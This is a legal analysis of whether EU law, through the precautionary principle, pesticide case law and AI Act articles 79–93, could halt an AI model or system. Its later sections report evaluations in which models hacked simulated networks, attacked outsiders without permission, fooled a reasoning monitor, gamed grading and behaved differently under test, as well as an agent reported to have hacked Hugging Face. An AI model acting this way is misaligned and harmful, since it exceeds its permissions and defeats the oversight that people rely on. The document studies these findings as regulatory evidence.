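The *Blaise* case (C-616/17) began when environmental activists damaged cans of weedkiller in shops in three French towns. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation* (2019), the cans contained glyphosate, and some of them were the brand Roundup. The activists told the criminal court that they had wanted to warn people of the danger, and argued that the EU's pesticides regulation breached the precautionary principle. The French court asked the Court of Justice about four possible defects:

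- A company might be able to choose which ingredient of its product counted as the active substance.
- The authorities might neglect the combined effects of several ingredients.
- The company itself supplied the safety studies.
- The finished product might escape tests for cancer and other long-term effects.

The Court of Justice accepted that the legislature must comply with the principle when it writes rules on pesticides. The rules must give the authorities enough information to assess the risks to health, not just mention the principle.

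The judges found that the regulation met this standard. They considered its definition of an active substance clear enough and said it already required the authorities to consider combined effects. Companies had to supply the studies because they had to prove their products safe, but the authorities could not give those studies the most weight in every case. The judges also held that a product with long-term toxicity could not be authorised and that summary tests were not enough to rule out such toxicity.

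The judges interpreted the regulation in the legislature's favour by reading into it a requirement for long-term tests that it did not state expressly. Advocate General Sharpston had instead explained the omission as a compromise, since such tests would cost more and delay authorisation. *Fact or Fiction* objects that the judges never asked whether companies submitted such tests in practice.

The activists lost that argument, but the ruling later helped a campaign group, PAN Europe, in a case about the insecticide cypermethrin. EFSA had identified four critical areas of concern in 2018, and in 2021 the Commission renewed the approval subject to conditions. The Commission refused PAN Europe's request to reconsider. In February 2024 the General Court sided with the Commission, reasoning that an identified risk does not rule out renewal because the Commission can impose measures to reduce it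 (Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses PAN Europe’s action concerning risks*).

The higher court partly reversed that judgment on 18 December 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) explains that, under the precautionary principle, nobody may presume a pesticide harmless. Neither EFSA nor the member state leading the assessment had examined the long-term toxicity of the finished product, and the Commission could not infer from this that there was no problem. The Commission also had not shown that its measure to protect insects and similar animals outside the treated fields was realistic.

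This duty to look for danger is stricter than anything in the paraquat ruling, because an authority can breach it even when there is no evidence of harm. But it depends on a statute that requires the company to prove safety. The remedy was also modest, since the judges annulled parts of the Commission's refusal to review the approval but left the approval itself in place. In *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*, PAN Europe complains that the Commission responded with a lengthy procedure instead of a ban.

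### Emergency exceptions and repeated extensions

Belgium used the 120-day exception for pest emergencies to permit seeds treated with neonicotinoids after the EU had banned their outdoor use. PAN Europe and others challenged the permits, and in January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against Belgium's approach (Case C-162/21). PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026) summarises the ruling as barring governments from using the exception for pesticides or uses that the EU has banned on health or environmental grounds. The group says some governments still do this, including Belgium, which in 2026 allowed uses of cypermethrin that the EU had banned in 2021.

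On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled on extensions of pesticide approvals, which can keep a doubtful product on the market. A pesticide ingredient's first approval normally lasts no more than ten years. If the renewal review is late for reasons beyond the company's control, the Commission must extend the approval while the review continues. Three environmental groups had asked the Commission to reconsider extensions for boscalid, dimoxystrobin and glyphosate, and it had refused each time.

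The approval of boscalid, a fungicide, was due to expire in July 2018. The Commission extended it six times, the last time until April 2026, which added almost eight years to the original ten. It argued that it was waiting for EFSA's report, that several short extensions were better than one long one, and that problems in the member states did not make an extension unlawful. It also thought that the precautionary principle affected only the length of each extension.

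The judges annulled all three refusals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), an extension is a temporary exception that the Commission may not grant automatically or systematically. The Commission must work out how long each review needs and allow exactly that much time. It must also check whether the company contributed to the delay, for example by submitting poor data. In the boscalid judgment, the judges interpreted the rule on extensions in light of the precautionary principle. They added that an extension cannot keep a substance on the market for a period much longer than its first approval.

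The judges accepted that a company should not suddenly lose its approval because of delays it did not cause, and they did not say that a late review must end in a ban. But the Commission can restrict a substance before the review is finished.

In these cases, judges required authorities to be protective where legislation already specified what they had to check. An authority may not approve a product while solid evidence of danger remains unanswered, treat a missing test as reassurance, routinely extend an approval, or use an exception to get round a ban. The statement in the scrapie case goes further, since it would require an authority to act against any unacceptable risk. But the judges in these cases never ordered an authority to ban a product it had decided to leave on the market.

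Winning such a case may also change little. The foundation that won the glyphosate ruling sued the Commission again on 16 September 2026, this time for failing to act on that ruling. According to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026), the Commission had replied in July that a review of the one-year extension was now unnecessary because it had approved glyphosate for another ten years. Other groups had challenged the ten-year approval and were still waiting for a ruling at the end of October (Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026)). PAN Europe says the Commission has meanwhile proposed extensions for many more substances, now giving individual reasons for each.

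A pending case about the weedkiller S-metolachlor may test the duty more directly. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the German group that brought the case, argues in *DUH-Klage gegen Pestizid-Genehmigungen vor EU-Gericht* that a substance must leave the market as soon as there are serious safety concerns.

Campaigners against an AI model would find it harder to get into court than the groups in the cypermethrin case and the 2025 cases did. Those groups used a procedure that lets them ask an EU institution to review its own act or omission, but it covers only breaches of environmental law, and few complaints about AI would qualify. A member state can sue more easily, as Sweden did, so a government is the party most likely to argue that the Commission has done too little.

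### Must governments act against extinction risk?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, and that most experts who warn of the danger do not call it likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They argue that the stakes are too high for uncertainty to excuse inaction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which they say requires states to reduce the threat.

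The precautionary principle does not by itself turn permission to act into a duty to act. The Rio declaration stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but they may have other reasons to delay, such as the cost of a measure or doubts about whether it would work. The principle's status outside environmental law is also disputed. In the hormones case, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had become a general principle of international law.

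The argument therefore depends heavily on the right to life, which can oblige governments to protect people. But the European Court of Human Rights has often asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to life. That is difficult to show when nobody can estimate the probability of the danger.

Druzin and colleagues also say there is general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". EU judges would want more, because almost any imaginable risk is above zero, and *Pfizer* excludes measures based on conjecture. The possibility of extinction would justify acting on a much lower probability than usual, but judges would still need scientific evidence that the danger is real. Experiments on how models behave would be more useful evidence than a survey of opinions.

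Even if the EU had a duty to regulate AI, it would not necessarily have to halt any system. Druzin and colleagues object that the AI Act does not directly address extinction, though they acknowledge that it requires some systems to have a way to be switched off. Under the Code of Practice, companies are also asked to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The EU could reasonably reply that it is already regulating the danger, and the dispute would then be about whether it is doing enough. Courts have usually deferred to the authorities on that question.

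### Does precaution forbid every option?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because regulation creates risks too. Delaying a new drug for further testing protects patients from unknown side effects, but other patients may die of the disease the drug would have treated. A government that had to prevent every serious but uncertain harm could neither approve the drug nor refuse it.

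This objection is much stronger against a duty to act than against permission to act. A government that is merely allowed to act under uncertainty can choose which of the two risks to run. EU law also reduces the problem by letting the authority decide how much risk is acceptable and expecting it to consider the drawbacks of a ban.

Halting an AI model could do similar harm, since people may lose medical and scientific advances as well as money. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge the conflict when they encourage companies to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The EU courts' rule that health takes precedence over economic interests helps little here, because either choice may put lives at risk.

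One reply is to limit the principle to the worst harms. Sunstein proposed that governments take special precautions against catastrophes, particularly when they cannot estimate the probability, and pay more to avoid irreversible losses. They would still weigh the costs of the precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, set out stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that decision-makers should focus on avoiding the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and could not accept that outcome. The outcome must also be realistic, so that far-fetched scenarios do not trigger the principle.

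These limits answer Sunstein's objection when only one of the options could lead to catastrophe. Extinction is unacceptable and irreversible, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability, but experts dispute whether it is a realistic outcome. Gardiner's condition about gains is also hard to meet, because many people care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine.

A temporary halt is easier to defend than a permanent one, because it postpones most of these gains instead of giving them up. An authority can also lift a halt, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published it for download. But a delay can also do irreversible harm, because some patients may die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find.

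## Which EU powers could halt an AI model or system?

The precautionary principle creates no new powers, so an authority can halt an AI model or system only if legislation gives it the power to do so. In the BSE cases, that power came from two directives on veterinary checks. For AI, it would come mainly from the AI Act, which has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained software, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, and a system is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

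Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products on sale, enforce most of the rules on systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a hybrid model of enforcement. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the AI Act. It moved responsibility for some of the best-known systems from the national authorities to the AI Office and postponed many duties, but left the articles on halting models unchanged. The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

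### Alerts and evaluations

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. It can therefore be unsure whether the harm will happen, but it must say what the harm would be. A general worry about ever more capable models would not be enough, just as Italy needed specific evidence against GM maize.

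An alert allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate, after informing the board of member-state representatives, but does not itself halt a model or system. The Commission does not have to act on an alert or wait for one.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, if the company's documents do not provide enough information. The Commission may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate their systemic risks, even if it does not suspect a breach. These evaluations are the AI Act's closest equivalent to the scientific assessment that the judges required in *Pfizer*.

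*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The European Commission can demand the same access to a model that the company's employees have, including to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to the computers that run it. It can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also bring in outside experts, after checking whether they had contracts with the company in the previous 12 months. Members of the scientific panel can start without the usual call for applicants, which should save time in an emergency.

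The Commission sets a deadline for the company to give access but has no deadline for finishing the evaluation. Staffing may matter more than the rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Asking a company to withdraw its model

The main power to halt a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a company to do any of the following:

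- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mostly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- (b) reduce a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Only point (b) requires a serious and substantiated concern. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can ask for an extra safeguard, but it can ask for the model to be taken off the market whenever that is necessary and appropriate.

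The lack of a condition in point (c) looks like a drafting accident, though there are good arguments for reading the text literally. The legislature put a condition in point (b), so it could have put one in point (c) too. An evaluation may take months, so having to complete one first would make point (c) useless in an emergency. In the BSE cases, the Court of Justice refused to read the veterinary directives in a way that would have stopped the Commission from acting quickly. Point (a) also omits Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. If a company broke those duties and nobody had yet evaluated its model, point (c) would be the only part of Article 93 that the Commission could use.

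A company would answer that the harshest measure cannot be the one with the lowest legal threshold. It could cite recital 164 of the Act, which presents withdrawal as a way of enforcing companies' obligations. Recitals are not binding, but judges often use them to interpret unclear provisions. On this view, the Commission would have to identify an obligation the company had broken, and a danger alone would not be enough.

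The judges would probably take a middle position, because "necessary and appropriate" closely matches the first two parts of the proportionality test. The Commission would have to explain why milder steps, such as the safeguards in point (b), would not be enough. Outside an emergency, that would usually mean evaluating the model first. But point (c) has no wording like "evident", the word on which Italy's ban on GM maize failed in *Fidenato*, so the precautionary principle has more room to affect how much evidence the Commission needs.

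The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. Under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a fine does not itself halt a model, and Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties, so a company that expects to earn more than the fine could in theory keep selling while it disputes the request.

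Before the Commission asks for a withdrawal, the company normally has at least ten working days to comment, because Article 94 applies a rule from general product law. The Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages.

Most disputes may end before the Commission orders a withdrawal, because a company facing one has good reason to offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand, and if the company makes such an offer, the Commission can make it binding and close the matter.

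### Urgent interim measures

The Commission gave itself a faster way to act in July 2026. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, lets it order interim measures against a company before opening proceedings for a fine. These can include keeping a model off the market. Unlike Article 93, this provision refers to an order. It sets no minimum time for the company to reply and no end date for the measure.

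The Commission has to meet two conditions. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. There must also be a prima facie finding, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have infringed the Act.

The first condition fits the precautionary principle well, but the second must also be met. The Commission cannot use Article 5(3) against a company that appears to have followed the rules, however dangerous its model seems.

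However, few dangerous models will pass that test. Companies whose models pose systemic risks must assess and mitigate those risks (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). If outside researchers discovered that a model could help people make a pathogen, and its developer had missed this, the Commission could argue that the developer's tests were inadequate. That would often be enough for a first-sight finding.

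A power that requires a breach would not cover a model whose developer had tested it as well as anyone knew how, reported the results honestly and applied the best available safeguards, even if some danger remained. It might also not cover a dangerous model that is not classified as posing systemic risk, because its developer has no duty to mitigate such risks. The Commission could reclassify that model first, but this would take time. For a model with systemic risk that complies with the rules, Article 93(1)(b) is the safer choice, since it requires a serious concern but no breach.

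It is also doubtful whether the Commission could create this power. The Commission adopts implementing regulations to fill in the details of an act passed by the Parliament and the Council, and Article 291 TFEU does not allow such a regulation to add to that act or change it. As its legal basis, the Commission cites Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which covers the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers the arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. A temporary ban on a model is neither an evaluation nor a safeguard for the company.

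Some case law supports a challenger. In *Parliament v Council* (Case C-355/10, 2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders that the Council had adopted as a supplement to existing legislation. The rules let border guards stop ships and detain people, and the Court held that powers interfering so much with fundamental rights needed a decision by the legislature. Keeping a company's product off the market is a less serious interference, but it still restricts the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

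The legislature has also granted this kind of power expressly in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, whose own text includes a clause on interim measures in very similar words. The Parliament and the Council could have added such a clause for AI models in the Digital Omnibus, which they signed only 12 days before the Commission adopted its regulation.

The Commission's best reply comes from competition law. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures against companies, even though no legislation expressly gave it that power, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be of use. But in a 1984 case brought by Ford, the Court annulled an interim measure because it went beyond anything the final decision could have ordered. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act end in a fine, not a withdrawal,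 so the Commission would need to link its interim measure to Article 93, which it did not name as a legal basis.

Article 5(3) therefore seems open to challenge. It is also unclear how the Commission would punish a company that ignored an interim order, since Article 101 mentions measures requested under Article 93 but not interim orders. In an emergency, the Commission would be wise to request a withdrawal under Article 93(1)(c) with a shortened hearing, rather than rely on Article 5(3) alone.

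### Halting a system

For AI systems, the Act follows ordinary product-safety law more closely. Article 79 applies when a national authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition of such a risk comes from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it has the potential to do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use.

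That is a low threshold, but it only obliges the authority to examine whether the system complies with the Act. If the authority finds a breach, it must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and the ban counts as justified if nobody does. If there is an objection, Article 81 gives the Commission up to six months from the notification of the ban to decide. If the Commission approves the ban, the other member states must restrict the system too. These periods are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits.

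Under Article 79, authorities can open an inquiry when they suspect a risk, but they can halt the system only if they find a breach. Article 80 provides a similar procedure for cases where a company wrongly claims its system is not high-risk.

Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove that risk. The article does not mention a ban at this stage, but if no safeguard works, taking the system off the market may be the only measure left. Because "risk" includes the potential for harm, Article 82 suits the precautionary principle better than any other power in the Act.

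The legislature wrote no equivalent clause for models. A company could argue that the omission was deliberate, so a model that complies with the rules must be allowed to stay on the market. The Commission could reply that it needs no such clause, because Article 93(1)(b) and (c) do not mention a breach. The Commission has the stronger argument on point (b), but recital 164 makes point (c) harder.

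### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus left Articles 79 to 82 unchanged but delayed the rules that Article 82 depends on. These rules define high-risk systems and the duties attached to them. They were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 for safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an authority probably cannot apply Article 82 to any system, because none will legally count as high-risk before then.

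Even after those dates, the rules will cover a system already on sale only if its developer significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities are an exception, and their developers must comply by August 2030. Until the rules apply, a breach under Article 79 must be of rules already in force, chiefly the bans on prohibited practices and the transparency duties. The Omnibus added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, and this took effect on 2 December 2026.

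The Omnibus also changed who can act. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* shows, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is also responsible for AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines, which, according to PPC Land, include Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. National authorities keep responsibility for some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts.

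For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority, including those in Articles 79 and 82. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it can open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance", and it can enter and seal a company's premises in the EU. It can also use the remedies in the 2019 regulation, such as recalling a product or making it unusable. Companies that disobey face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of their average daily turnover, so the Commission can put more pressure on a company as the provider of a chatbot than as the developer of the underlying model.

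Under the Omnibus, a national authority that considers ChatGPT dangerous can no longer restrict it under the AI Act by itself. It has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the request must allege an infringement, not just a danger. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In the cases about food and GM crops, a worried government usually banned the product first and argued about the ban afterwards, which is now much harder to do with the most widely used AI systems.

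| Provision | Who acts | What they must show | What they can do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 90 | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk | Alert the AI Office | None set |
| Article 92 | Commission | Documents that do not settle compliance, or systemic risks to investigate | Evaluate the model | Deadline for access only |
| Article 93(1)(b) | Commission | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Request safeguards | Usually 10 working days to comment |
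| Article 93(1)(c) | Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Usually 10 working days to comment |
| Article 5(3), implementing regulation | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Order interim measures, including a market ban | Immediate |
| Article 79 | National authority or AI Office | Sufficient reason to see a risk, then a breach | Require correction, withdrawal or recall, then ban | At most 15 working days to comply |
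| Article 82 | National authority or AI Office | A risk from a high-risk system that complies | Require measures to remove the risk | Set by the authority, from December 2027 |

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Neither the Commission nor any national authority is publicly known to have used the AI Act to halt a model or system by early December 2026, and no EU court appears to have ruled on such a halt. Italy's data protection authority brought about a temporary suspension of ChatGPT in the country in 2023. But it acted under privacy law, over alleged breaches in how OpenAI used personal data, so the case offers little guidance about acting on an unproven danger.

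The Commission had several reasons to consider its new powers. Stan reports that days before they took effect, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

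On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

As of November, the Commission had still only asked questions. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to ensure the Commission followed up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

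Following *Pfizer*, a careful authority would ask questions first, though the campaigners' impatience is understandable. The answers could become the scientific basis for a later measure, and could also reveal the apparent infringement that Article 5(3) requires.

Enforcement against systems was even less advanced. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the Commission was still consulting on its procedural rules for systems in mid-November. The AI Office could already use its main powers, but companies did not yet know exactly how they would get access to its files.

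### Models inside the company and copies outside it

The incidents also exposed a gap in the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers test them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

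If an escaped agent runs on a model that the company already sells, the Commission can treat the escape as evidence about that model. If the company has never released the model, the Commission may have nothing to withdraw. It could still argue that the rules apply by citing recital 97, which treats a company's internal use of its own model as outside the rules only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products, or breaks into other people's computers, arguably fails that test, but a recital is weak support for this argument.

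Article 5(3) lets the Commission keep a model from reaching the market, but only if there is an apparent infringement, and the Act gives a company few duties it could breach before release. One is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. A missed notification might technically be enough to block a model, though it would be a weak reason for doing so.

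Once a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission can ask the developer to stop distributing them, but this does not affect existing copies. National authorities could still act against systems that other companies build with those copies, one system at a time, but they could do little about someone who runs the model privately.

A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market. It would protect Europeans from harm that depends on access to the model in Europe, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot. But the company could still run the same model in California, and an agent that escaped there could attack computers in Paris.

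## Would a precautionary halt of an AI model survive in court?

Suppose a company releases a new general-purpose AI model that can work alone for days on its customers' computers. The model has harmed nobody, but the Commission fears that people could lose control of it, meaning it might act against their wishes in ways they could not stop or undo. Under Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act, the Commission asks the company to stop offering the model in the EU for six months. The company complies to avoid a fine, then asks the General Court to annul the decision.

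No court has ruled on a precautionary halt of an AI model, so any answer is a prediction that applies judgments about food, drugs and chemicals to hypothetical facts.

The result would depend mainly on the evidence in the Commission's file when it acted. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance held that judges assess a measure by the facts that "were or should have been available" at the time (paragraph 248). If the model attacked somebody a month after the halt, the Commission could adopt a new decision, but it could not use the attack to defend the old one. Because the test includes facts that "should have been" available, and the Commission can demand access to the model, it would have trouble explaining why it had not looked.

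| | Theory and expert opinion only | Test results as well | Test results and a real incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence | Doubtful | Probably enough | Enough |
| Scientific assessment | Too thin if the Commission could have run tests | Adequate if it covers this model, its safeguards and its awareness of tests | Adequate if it also explains the incident |
| Choice of risk level | Cannot replace missing evidence | For the Commission | For the Commission |
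| Proportionality | Testing first is an obvious milder step | Full halt doubtful, limits on autonomous use defensible | Full halt defensible while no safeguard is ready |
| Review | A time limit does not cure the other defects | Helps if testing continues | Helps if testing continues |
| Likely winner | Company | Commission, if the restriction is narrow | Commission |

### Theory and expert opinion

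Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Suppose the Commission's file contains his warning and some theoretical papers on how a capable model might evade its operators.

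The company would cite the International AI Safety Report, a research review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The February 2026 edition described wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is, and concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause it. The Commission would reply that an assessment has to use the latest research, and that test results from later that year have weakened the conclusion about abilities.

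Scientific disagreement would not defeat the Commission. Its guidelines of 2000 let an authority rely on a credible minority of scientists, and in *Pfizer* the Council could usually win by showing that experts disagreed. The difficulty is that Christiano predicts an effect nobody has observed, based on how companies train their models, whereas SEAC in 1996 examined ten patients and inferred the most likely cause. His warning is also about AI in general and contains no information about the model on sale.

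The AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control" among the risks of the most capable models (recital 110), and its definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm. The company could therefore hardly dismiss loss of control as conjecture. But the legislature only identified a danger that the authorities should look for, and did not find that any particular model posed it.

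The Commission's lawyers might also argue that one reason the *Pfizer* judges required a minimum of evidence does not apply to general-purpose models. Feed additives already needed authorisation before sale, and these models do not. But the judges' other reason still applies. Nobody can prove that a capable model will never escape human control, so if theory alone could justify a halt, any advanced model on the market could be halted.

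*Gowan* is the best precedent for the Commission, because the Court of Justice accepted thin evidence of risk even though an official assessment had cleared the fungicide. But unlike the AI company, Gowan had to prove that its product was safe.

Even if the judges accepted theory as a starting point, the Commission would probably lose on its assessment, which has to be as thorough as the circumstances allow. The Commission could have tested the model itself under Article 92, so opinions about AI in general would not be enough. Declaring that it will tolerate only a tiny risk of losing control would not solve this, because the Commission would still need some evidence of whether the model exceeded that limit.

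The answer might change if the company had refused or delayed access. Judges are unlikely to let a company rely on a lack of data that it caused. In the 2025 pesticide cases, they told the Commission to check whether the producer had contributed to the delay.

### Test results

Tests can provide evidence of what a model can do and of what it tends to do. A model that can break into a network when told to may never do so unasked.

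In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model never succeeded. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

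*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of tendency. AISI researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, giving the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts in each. They then checked whether it attacked outsiders unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. The rate was 8 per cent or less for the other six models, two of which never tried.

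If the Commission had results like these for the new model, it would probably have enough evidence to act. As with the feed antibiotics, the danger depends on a chain of events. The model must be able to get past other people's defences, it must do so without permission, its operators must fail to notice or stop it in time, and people must then be unable to regain control. The network test bears on the first step and the simulated exercises on the second. There is also some evidence for the third, because Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 in a separate incident. The monitor read the model's reasoning, which made the attack look legitimate.

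These findings do not show that people would be unable to regain control. The Council's evidence in *Pfizer* also left the final harm unproved, since nobody had shown that patients were falling ill because of virginiamycin. But doctors had already seen other drugs fail against resistant bacteria, so the feared harm was familiar. People have never permanently lost control of an AI model, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of it happening.

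The lack of a precedent affects the choice of risk level. The Commission may act on a lower probability when the harm would be severe and permanent, and permanent loss of control is a clear example. But under paragraph 153 of *Pfizer*, an authority may also consider how concrete the risk looks on present knowledge, and there the company has the better argument. The choice belongs to the Commission, so the judges would probably accept it either way, as long as the Commission had explained it.

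### What only the company knows

In the decided cases, much of the evidence was public. Scientists could buy virginiamycin, count dead bees or inspect olive trees without the producer's help. But an AI company holds most of the relevant data itself, including how it trained the model, how many customers let the model act on its own, what they let it access, and how often the company's monitors raise an alarm. Without this information, the Commission could describe the hazard but could hardly judge how many people it threatened. The Dutch government neglected that part of the assessment in the fortified foods case.

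Outside researchers are poorly placed to show why a model behaves as it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models whose reasoning leads to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, which would support part of Christiano's theory. But they call their evidence for the cause relatively indirect, because they lacked information about the training. The Commission can ask for much more information than AISI had, and a court might reasonably expect it to do so before a six-month halt.

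Test results for one AI model may justify testing another, but they are a poor basis for the Commission to halt it, even if relying on them would save time. In *Alpharma*, the Council used evidence about other antibiotics against bacitracin zinc. That worked because most scientists thought the drugs shared a mechanism. AI models are less uniform, even when they come from the same company. For example, Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 per cent of runs.

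The company would also have better procedural protection than Alpharma had. The antibiotics ban was a regulation of general application, and the judges held that the right to be heard, which applies in a procedure against a specific person, did not extend to it (paragraph 388 of *Alpharma*). A halt under Article 93 targets one company, so the Commission must first give that company a chance to answer its main evidence, unless the matter is too urgent. Some of that evidence might come from a government laboratory that does not want to publish details of an attack. The Commission would then have to disclose enough for the company to answer, or risk losing the case because it relied on a document the company never saw.

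### From rats to models

The Council withdrew virginiamycin partly because of an experiment on bacteria in live rats. The Commission would be making the same kind of inference about AI, from a controlled experiment to what could happen outside it. Both experiments used favourable conditions. The rat study used closely matched bacteria, and AISI turned off safeguards and left out defenders. Experiments like these can show that something is possible, but they give little idea of how often it will happen.

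The AI evidence is better than the rat study in one respect, because the laboratory can test the product that customers use, while a rat is only a substitute for a person. The saccharin warnings turned out to be a false alarm because rats differ from people, and a company could not make quite the same objection to a test of its own model. Researchers can also repeat a test hundreds of times and change one condition at a time.

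However, unlike bacteria exchanging genes, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which can distort the result in either direction. It may attack more readily than it would in real life if it infers that its surroundings are simulated and nobody could get hurt, or behave better than usual if it infers that someone is checking its conduct.

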